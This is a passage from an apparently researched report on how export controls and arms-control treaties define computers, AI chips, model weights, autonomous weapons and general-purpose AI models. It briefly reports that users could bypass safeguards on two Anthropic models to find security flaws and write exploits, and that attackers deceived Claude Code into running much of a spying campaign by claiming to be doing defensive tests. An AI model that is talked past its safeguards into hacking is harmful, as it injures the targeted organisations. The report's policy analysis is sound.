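| **October 1995** | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian | Tier 3 sales without a licence | Forecasts of what foreign buyers could soon get elsewhere |
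| **July 1999** | 6,500 and 12,300 | The same | Faster processors in business computers |
| **February 2000** | 12,500 and 20,000 | The same | Faster processors again |
| **August 2000** | 28,000 for all users | The same | Wide commercial availability |
| **January 2001** | 85,000 | The same | Faster servers, and clusters of small machines |
| **January 2002** | 190,000 | The same | Faster servers |

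The rows do not all measure the same restriction, but the figures rose almost a thousandfold in eight years. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* reports President Clinton's argument that American industry and national security would both suffer without the 1999 changes. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explains that 28,000 MTOPS was a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers up to that speed were widely available. Officials were therefore basing the limit far more on what they could no longer stop than on what weapons designers needed. Those needs would have been a poor guide anyway, since American scientists had designed most of the country's nuclear weapons on computers slower than a late-1990s desktop.

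Congress tried to slow the increases after American computers turned up in Russian and Chinese military research facilities. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, the defence act for 1998 made exporters notify the government of certain planned sales. Any increase in the notification level had to wait 180 days, in which time computer speeds grow by about a quarter if they double every 18 months. Congress later cut the period to 60 days.

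A worse problem was that buyers could get around limits on single machines by linking many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* called the system ineffective for this reason in December 2000. Some clusters already reached 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for one machine. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* reports that GAO faulted the administration for leaving clustering out of its calculations.

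Most other suppliers coordinated their computer controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, which moved more slowly. *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the American rules adopted the group's increase in the control threshold from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS only in December 2003. Two years later the group replaced MTOPS with a formula that weights vector processors, which were typical of specialised supercomputers, three times as heavily as ordinary ones. An office server therefore scored lower than a purpose-built scientific machine with the same raw speed.

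### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States set new export limits on the chips that train and run AI models. The limits use a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting only the chip's slower speed at high-precision arithmetic.

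The 2022 rule covered only chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the computing power of its A100 but cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In October 2023, BIS removed the connection speed criterion. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes its replacement, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The revised rule covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Without the density limit, a buyer could avoid the rule by combining several small, efficient chips.

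BIS also created a "grey zone" below the main limits, where exporters had to notify the agency before selling. Manufacturers then designed chips to fit the new thresholds too.

| Nvidia chip | Limit it avoided | The chip's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| **A800** | Connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second | 400 |
| **RTX 4090 D** | TPP of 4,800 | About 4,700 |
| **H20** | TPP of 2,400, the edge of the grey zone | 2,368 |

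The RTX 4090 D is a gaming card, and the rule is more lenient towards chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The H20 showed that the rule's performance measure leaves out memory speed. It can read its memory faster than an H100, which matters because a chip running an AI model to answer users' questions often spends more time fetching data than calculating. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, then agreed a few months later to grant licences. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, and it also set a limit on memory speed.

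Chip factories face a related problem because customers can lie about a design's performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that an advanced processor exceeds the limits. A trusted designer can rebut this presumption, and so can an approved packaging company that confirms the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that threshold rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Scheduling these increases in advance spares officials the repeated revisions of the 1990s, but they have to predict correctly how fast the industry will progress.

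Another rule from January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited how much computing power whole countries could import. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* puts the cap for most countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Chinese companies could also rent powerful chips in other countries without importing any.

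A rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets remote access to advanced computing. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 chips. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. It counts linked data centres together, which addresses much of the clustering problem GAO found in 2000.

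The rule depends heavily on what the exporter knows. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers. Chips already installed abroad can come under the control when the operator takes on a new client. The rule also has an exemption based on purpose, for the "commercial recommender systems" that shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, though an operator could have trouble proving that rented chips are used for nothing else.

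The older limits on individual chips still apply. *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that before November, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China or another restricted country, wherever those companies operated. The new rule extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their use.

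### Basic research and the public domain

Export controls also cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a listed item. Because scientists constantly exchange information, the main supplier groups exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. The missile regime's annex defines such research as work to learn about fundamental principles that is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". It defines information in the public domain as information available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", even if it is under copyright.

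Neither exemption covers equipment. A physicist may discuss laser theory with a colleague in Tehran but needs a licence to send them a listed laser.

American law has a related exemption for "fundamental research", which depends mainly on whether scientists ordinarily publish the results and are free to do so. If a company funds a university project and can veto publication, the work may lose the exemption even when it has no practical use. A restriction on publication is easier to check than a scientist's aim because it is usually in the contract.

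A Dutch case shows how narrowly a court can read the research exemption. The virologist Ron Fouchier had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and in 2012 the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending his paper to the American journal *Science*. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence. The next year a court held that the work was not basic research because it had a practical aim, and that the results were not in the public domain because they were unpublished. An appeals court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding how the exemptions should apply.

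The public-domain exemption can also give people a reason to publish more. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The exemption reflected the difficulty of controlling something anyone could read, along with American protection for free speech, and it applied whether or not the software was dangerous.

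### Intrusion software and the amendment of 2017

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software". Its members were worried about companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments, which used them to spy on journalists and dissidents. The definition covers software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or alter how a program runs to make it follow outside instructions.

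The drafters controlled the products used to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, partly because doing so could have turned victims into exporters if they crossed a border with an infected phone. The technology control caused most of the trouble, because researchers often demonstrate a security flaw by writing a short program that exploits it, and the explanation of how to do that is technology for developing intrusion software.

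Security research usually fell outside both general exemptions, which covered public information and basic research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone tells the manufacturer privately, so that engineers can fix it before criminals learn about it. The information is therefore not public, and the work is not basic research because it has a practical aim. When BIS proposed rules to apply the control in May 2015, companies complained that they would need licences to discuss flaws with their own foreign staff. BIS withdrew the proposal after receiving more than 200 comments, most of them critical. In the same year, HP pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty over Japan's version of the rules.

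After a largely unsuccessful attempt in 2016, members amended the control in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose. Researchers may send details of a flaw across a border to those responsible for fixing it, but they cannot rely on the exemption to sell the same details to a spyware company. Members also narrowed the control on products by replacing "operation of, or communication with" with "command and control", which better describes what a spyware operator does. The United States' own version took effect in March 2022.

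The original definition used a design test, which described the spyware reasonably well. The test failed because defenders needed the same knowledge as attackers, and the drafters had to add a purpose test to distinguish defenders from attackers.

### American controls on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. The AI Diffusion Rule added weights to the American control list. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) explains that the new entry, 4E091, covered weights from training that took more than 10^26 operations, but only if they were unpublished. BIS also excluded unpublished models weaker than the best published one.

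A company that sent its weights to a single foreign customer could therefore need a licence, while a competitor that let anyone download a similar model did not. BIS excluded published weights because it could not recall a file that thousands of people had copied, and because outside researchers rely on such weights. The exclusion also had little effect at the time, since no published model was known to have passed the limit. As published models improved, however, it would have exempted increasingly powerful systems.

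The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal removed the entry on weights. BIS never applied the entry, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

On 12 June 2026 the government used another method to control AI models, sending the AI company Anthropic an is-informed letter about two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly heard that users could bypass the safeguards and get the models to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at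 short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter cited a catch-all for goods that might reach foreign military intelligence agencies, and a power to temporarily control emerging technologies. Treating access to a model as an export was new. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that export law developed around separate transfers of identifiable items, whereas users send a model questions continuously. It is therefore unclear whether the export is the model's weights, its answer or the capability behind the answer.

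CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government first let selected organisations use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. A letter can take effect within hours, much faster than a new list entry. But this letter was never published, and Anthropic said that other companies' models could do the same things. Those companies had no threshold to check their models against.

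### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) published the draft as Announcement 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), and took comments until 15 November. It was still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared.

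The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six bans and 17 licence requirements in China's draft export rules, based on a technology's capability, its sensitive uses and the data behind it. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft bans exports of technology for generating malicious code if it meets certain performance figures and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps to find security flaws needs only a licence, presumably because defenders use it too. The draft also bans exports of high-performance AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that serve defence or other highly sensitive systems, while other capable agents need a licence.

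The test based on data considers what a model was trained on, regardless of its purpose or performance. China bans exporting a model trained on "core data", a legal category for information vital to national security, and requires a licence for one trained on the less sensitive "important data". A model can be exempt from the licence requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and it meets several other conditions. A foreign buyer could hardly check what a model was trained on, because the weights do not come with a list of the training data.

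For the most capable models, the draft requires a licence to export weights, source code and other core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines each:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations in training. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
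- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models did.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, on overall performance or on a narrower measure such as safety, training efficiency or number of uses.

A threshold based on parameter count suits Chinese companies' models better than one based on training operations, because many of these companies build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stop just below 2 trillion, as chip designers have kept chips just below TPP limits. The limit may also become outdated quickly. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

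A ranking needs no such revision because the top ten changes with the technology, as did the 1926 standard of "modern fighting aeroplanes". However, the draft does not name a ranking body, and published rankings often disagree, so it is unclear which one would apply. A small model could need a licence because it was cheap to train, then no longer need one a month later when competitors overtook it.

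MOFCOM also says that installing a restricted model on foreign computers counts as an export, in questions and answers reprinted by IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Letting foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count, and neither does installing a lightweight version on a customer's own device. The US government had taken the opposite view on access four months earlier, in its letter to Anthropic. The Chinese rule is easier to apply, but a foreign hacker who only needs the model's answers can still get them.

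The draft does not cover technology that is already in the public domain. Unlike the American rule on weights, it would require a company to apply for a licence before publishing a restricted model for the first time, although MOFCOM promises automatic licences for open-source releases. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before exporting them. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered, released models openly and licensed them abroad within a week of the announcement.

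## Defining AI weapons and AI models by purpose

Export rules for AI models mostly rely on figures such as the number of operations used in training. Diplomats in Geneva instead define autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own, by what the whole system does, regardless of its software. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that not every autonomous weapon uses AI.

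### The working definition in the UN talks

A group of governmental experts has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the protocols on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon "functionally integrated" with other technology, so that the whole can "identify, select, and engage" a target and no human operator intervenes in those tasks.

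The Harpy, an Israeli flying munition that destroys enemy radars, meets this description. Aurel Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that soldiers can launch it towards an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Humans compiled the library and chose the area, but the draft still covers the Harpy because it includes systems whose operators set the parameters of their targets.

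### Narrower and broader definitions

China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 paper for the same talks. It covered only weapons that were lethal, worked without human control for their entire task, could not be stopped once started, struck indiscriminately, and learned in ways that expanded their abilities beyond what humans expect. The Harpy lacks at least two of these five features, since it attacks only radars and does not learn. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate ones. A ban using this definition would therefore have required China, or any other country, to give up very little. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" systems with roughly these features and regulating the rest.

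The American military's 2012 definition covers weapons that "can select and engage targets" once someone activates them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that this definition depends on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. A U.S. Senate bill goes further by covering weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The word "or", read on its own, extends the bill to a drone that recognises tanks automatically but leaves the decision to fire to its pilot.

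| Definition | What the weapon must do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| **China, 2018** | Meet all five conditions, including being impossible to stop | Covers almost no existing weapon |
| **UN draft, December 2025** | Identify, select and engage | Covers the Harpy and similar weapons |
| **US military** | Select and engage | Covers much the same weapons |
| **US Senate bill** | Identify, select or engage | Adds weapons that automate only one step |

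The experts spent a lot of time on the word "identify", which they dropped in May 2025 and restored in December. Sari argues for dropping it again because people and machines share the work of identifying a target, so a state could claim that its weapon is exempt by pointing to some small human contribution to that step. In his view, "select", understood to include identification, is enough.

### "Designed to" or "can"

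At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, India proposed replacing "can" with "designed to". Transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that Ireland called this a loophole and that Mexico thought it would exclude a whole range of weapons. Under India's wording, a government could buy drones designed for remote control, install software that lets them hunt for targets by themselves, and argue that they were still remote-controlled drones. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over almost the same words in 1972 when defining missile defences.

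The group did not adopt India's position. On 4 September its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on "what a system is capable of doing", not on its designed purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript.

The definition depends on use as well as capability, because it excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. Under American definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank for itself. A stored missile can be used either way, so its status under the exclusion depends on how somebody fires it.

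The exclusion also applies to a "specific group of targets", a phrase several delegations found too vague. The chairman explained that it meant a group the attackers had themselves identified, such as a particular formation of vehicles. "Enemy tanks in this valley" would not qualify, because the weapon would still be selecting among them. Ireland and Brazil also raised the problem of a delay between choosing a target and attacking it. If an operator chooses a convoy at noon and the munition attacks at midnight, the trucks may be carrying refugees by then. To address this, the chairman proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement.

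Delegations also argued about whether a weapon had to be lethal to meet the definition. South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force, while Panama asked whether it would then exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb. The chairman's compromise added the mention of lethal force but kept a clause under which a lethal system still counts when an army uses it only to injure people or destroy equipment.

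### When a general-purpose model becomes part of a weapon

A general-purpose AI model is not an autonomous weapon under any of these definitions. An army might use one to translate documents. If engineers connect the same model to an armed drone, and the two together can find and attack targets, the combination becomes an autonomous weapon with the model as one component. The model's weights need not change. During the August session the chairman replaced "functionally integrated" with the simpler phrase "operate together", which makes this a little clearer.

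If the army instead asks the model to rank possible targets and an officer approves each strike, this probably falls outside the definition. Australia said at the same session that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon. Conn (2025) warns in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that such systems may cause many civilian deaths and still escape attention because humans remain formally in charge. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is right, the officers' approval kept Lavender outside the definition but added very little human judgement.

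A definition can also cover such tools by specifying who uses them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI as systems that national armed forces develop, operate or use. That includes targeting software, but it also includes payroll software and excludes a rebel group's armed drones. The definition works well enough for marking out a field of research, but a treaty that used it would cover most office software in every defence ministry.

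### What the talks and the review conference produced

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It omitted a paragraph in the December draft directing states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, the chairman removed the paragraph on 3 September because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion, and later complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute.

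The paragraph mattered for general-purpose models because it was the draft's clearest limit on making weapons rather than using them. But it applied to weapon systems, and a company that sold a model to an army would not have been making a weapon system.

In November the convention's review conference in Geneva had to decide what to do with the report. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus. On 21 November its members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

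Russia had already told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It nevertheless accepted the experts' report, as did China, though a definition is easier to accept when it does not yet prohibit anything. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) had called the draft definition "workable" and asked states not to narrow it. Its proposals for a future treaty would ban autonomous weapons "designed or used" to target people directly, so the ban would cover a weapon designed for this purpose even if it were first used for another, as well as any other autonomous weapon used in this way.

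### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

A purpose test could also apply to the model itself. The best example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, although it is a product safety law and not an arms treaty. Many of the duties it imposes depend on a system's "intended purpose", which it defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. Evidence of the purpose includes the company's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. Much the same evidence would show what a munition was designed for, but the Act requires the company to give most of it to customers or regulators.

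The EU AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so a company that sells software for sorting job applications has to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Those duties don't apply to similar software sold for sorting recipes.

This approach is hard to apply when the provider has no particular use in mind. A large language model can sort applications and recipes, and its developer may truthfully say that it was built for neither. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models. Lawmakers added such rules before the Act passed, and defined a general-purpose AI model by what it can do, regardless of what its developer intended. It must show "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and other companies must be able to build it into their own products. Stricter duties apply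 to the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the computation used in training.

The Act also covers customers who change a product's purpose. If a bank sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. Responsibility therefore moves to whoever chose the sensitive use. The rule works best for a bank with a compliance department and is of little help against a user who conceals the new purpose.

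The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion narrow. If a company sells one system to both an army and a hospital, the Act still covers the hospital's version. It also covers an army system that the police later borrow.

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, whereas the Act's exclusion for scientific research mentions both. A developer that supplied a general-purpose model only to a defence ministry would still have a good argument that the Act does not apply, because national security remains the responsibility of EU member states.

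Arms treaties usually cover military items and exempt civilian ones. The AI Act does the reverse by exempting military AI, so it has no rule for deciding when a model is a weapon. A treaty drafter could still borrow its definition of a general-purpose model.

### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Other countries' laws don't offer much more. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions where no company trains frontier models, including the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions tend to appear in guidance and strategy papers, which nobody can enforce.

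In the same survey, prohibitions on what people do with an AI system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. Legislators outside the leading AI countries seem to prefer rules about use, perhaps because they regulate the companies and agencies that use models but have little power over the foreign developers. Schwab and colleagues point out that such rules can't be enforced until harm has occurred.

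The survey left out the United States and China, where developers build most of the strongest models, and domestic laws have different purposes from treaties. But it is still good evidence that negotiators could not simply adopt a definition most countries already use.

### Type and quantity for an AI model

The general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological weapons conventions seems a natural candidate for defining AI weapons, because its drafters had to deal with substances that have many peaceful uses. Adapted to AI, it might cover every model that could give serious help with an attack, unless the holder intends the model for permitted purposes and its type and quantity fit those purposes. Nobody has agreed on such a rule, so what follows is an attempt to apply it.

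Type is the easier condition to adapt to AI models. A developer can train a model further on malicious code, remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, or connect it to tools for scanning other people's networks. Each change narrows the range of plausible uses. If a translation agency has a model with all three changes, the model's type does not fit the agency's stated purpose. A security company hired to test banks' defences might have good reason to want the same model, much as a laboratory testing gas masks needs some sarin.

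Quantity is much harder to apply to AI models. An army needs tonnes of a chemical but only one copy of a model. Copying the file takes almost no effort, so counting copies would be pointless. A better measure is the computing power available to run the model, which determines how much work it can do.

Suppose a town council with 500 employees runs a model on its own server, which can produce 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 432 million a day. If each employee uses 50,000 tokens a day, the council needs 25 million, or about 6 per cent of the server's capacity. An army depot with 17 times as much solvent as its soldiers could use would have to explain the surplus, but the council's spare capacity is normal because organisations routinely buy computers for their busiest hour and leave them idle at night.

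The council's needs could also change within a week. If its staff start using AI agents that work through long tasks on their own, consumption might rise seventeenfold and the surplus would disappear. If the council wanted to misuse the model, it could rent more capacity for a weekend and then give it back, leaving no stockpile for an inspector to find. Logs of what the model did would be better evidence than capacity, but they would expose the council's confidential business, and the operator could delete them.

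### Developers, deployers and users

The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts toxic chemicals "intended" for permitted purposes but does not specify whose intention counts. This seldom causes difficulty, because a drum of chemicals is in one place and usually has one holder. An AI model can at once have a developer, a deployer that builds it into a service, and millions of users, all with different aims.

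Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a case in which these aims differed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The tool carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign by itself, and roughly four of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic had built and run the tool to help programmers. The attackers lied to the company about their purpose and falsely told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm.

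| Whose intent counts | Is the model a weapon in this case? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer or deployer** | No, because Anthropic meant it for programming | Misses any customer who hides a hostile purpose |
| **User** | Only in the attackers' hands | Evidence usually comes during or after the attack |
| **Anyone with access** | Yes, for every customer | One criminal changes the status of a tool that millions use |

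Counting the user's intent comes closest to how the law treats chemicals. If one buyer plans to make mustard gas from a factory's solvent, only that buyer's share becomes a weapon. The seller may still be guilty of a crime, depending on what the seller knew. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of an ingredient for mustard gas in the 1980s. In 2007 an appeals court found that he had known what Iraq would do with the chemical and sentenced him to 17 years in prison for complicity in war crimes.

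For a model, the buyer's share would be the user's access, which a company can cut off if it runs the model on its own computers, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts involved. A company that has published a model's weights can neither see how others use them nor take them back. It could still be responsible for what it knew when it published, but with a general-purpose model it knows only that someone will probably misuse it, as a seller of kitchen knives does.

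### A treaty that presumes the aim

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids the need to prove anyone's intentions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, published it as an illustration for governments. The draft would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is a capability threshold, but nobody could safely test whether a model had crossed it, and waiting to see what the model did would be even more dangerous.

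The draft therefore adds a presumption about purpose. The parties "shall" assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it exceeds the treaty's limits on training and the treaty's agency has not explicitly authorised it.

If a group of hospitals trained a very large model to detect cancer and exceeded the limit without asking for permission, the treaty would treat the project as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if everyone believed its purpose was medical. Under the clause, the hospitals could not prove otherwise. The European Defence Community treaty of 1952 similarly classed any nuclear fuel beyond 500 grams a year as weapon material.

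The hospitals could still cite their purpose if they applied for permission before training. The agency's council could allow larger training runs for medical technology and some other activities by a two-thirds vote. The council would therefore consider purpose before the work begins, when the agency can still attach conditions. This would also give the council a great deal of power over ordinary research, and its members might vote for reasons unrelated to safety.

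A laboratory that stays within the limits would still break the treaty if it tried to build superintelligence, because the first article bans seeking to develop it "by any means". Other states would then need evidence of intent, such as internal plans or a defector's testimony, so the presumption does little to help decide small cases, though it makes large ones easy.

MIRI's definition of AI chips has a similar structure. It covers chips "designed primarily" for AI computation, and hardware originally meant for something else may also count if people can effectively repurpose it. Without that addition, a manufacturer could avoid the definition by selling a powerful AI chip as a graphics card. But the addition makes the definition's scope depend on what engineers can do with other hardware, so MIRI leaves the details to an annex. MIRI describes its numbers as guesses and says its staff are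 not experts in international law.

### Is treating AI as a weapon a category error?

Dodge and Hochberg think that the whole effort rests on a mistake. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, they argue, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over what goes into it, such as chips, factories, talent and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning, a fraudulent email at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They want the United States to deny China chips and other inputs instead of negotiating. (A footnote says that Claude, one of Anthropic's models, largely wrote the section containing this argument, with editing by the two authors.)

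Chemicals such as chlorine are general-purpose too. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chlorine when its holder intends to use it as a weapon, but it doesn't cap stocks of chlorine or treat the chemical industry as an arsenal. So having many uses does not by itself make a technology impossible to cover in a weapons definition. The diplomats in Geneva avoid the supposed error differently, by defining the armed system rather than the model.

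Dodge and Hochberg also weaken their own case. They say that computing power, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet the export controls they favour depend on tracking chips and limiting who can use them. Export controls do have an advantage over a treaty, because a supplier doesn't need the buyer's cooperation to refuse a sale. But Dodge and Hochberg concede that current enforcement has gaps, and they describe smuggling and Chinese firms' use of foreign cloud services.

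Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who want arms control for military AI, know of no comparable measurement that would reveal what harm an AI system might do. Armies also gave up chemical weapons after coming to see them as of limited use, whereas they want AI for nearly everything, from logistics to targeting.

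AI models resemble biological weapons more closely than chemical ones, because a small culture can be grown into a large one, much as a single copy of a model can be turned into a thousand. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines these weapons by purpose, but it still has no inspectors to apply that definition.

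## Defining AI models by computing power or capability

Limits on computing power apply regardless of the owner's intent, as the 1922 speed limit for German aircraft did, so regulators don't have to decide whose intent counts. A developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will exceed the limit. Most laws that single out the most powerful AI models use such a limit, and so do several draft treaties.

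### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second are more like the car's speed.

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make the prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

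The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. The model uses only 37 billion of those parameters to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute is estimated at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times as much, and would put the model over the EU's main limit. A rule therefore has to count only the operations the chips perform.

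An inspector can check the figure against the chips' running time and speed. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 10^25 operations. The estimate implies that they averaged a third of that speed, which is plausible for a large training run. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so a false declaration would also have to match those records.

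### Thresholds in law

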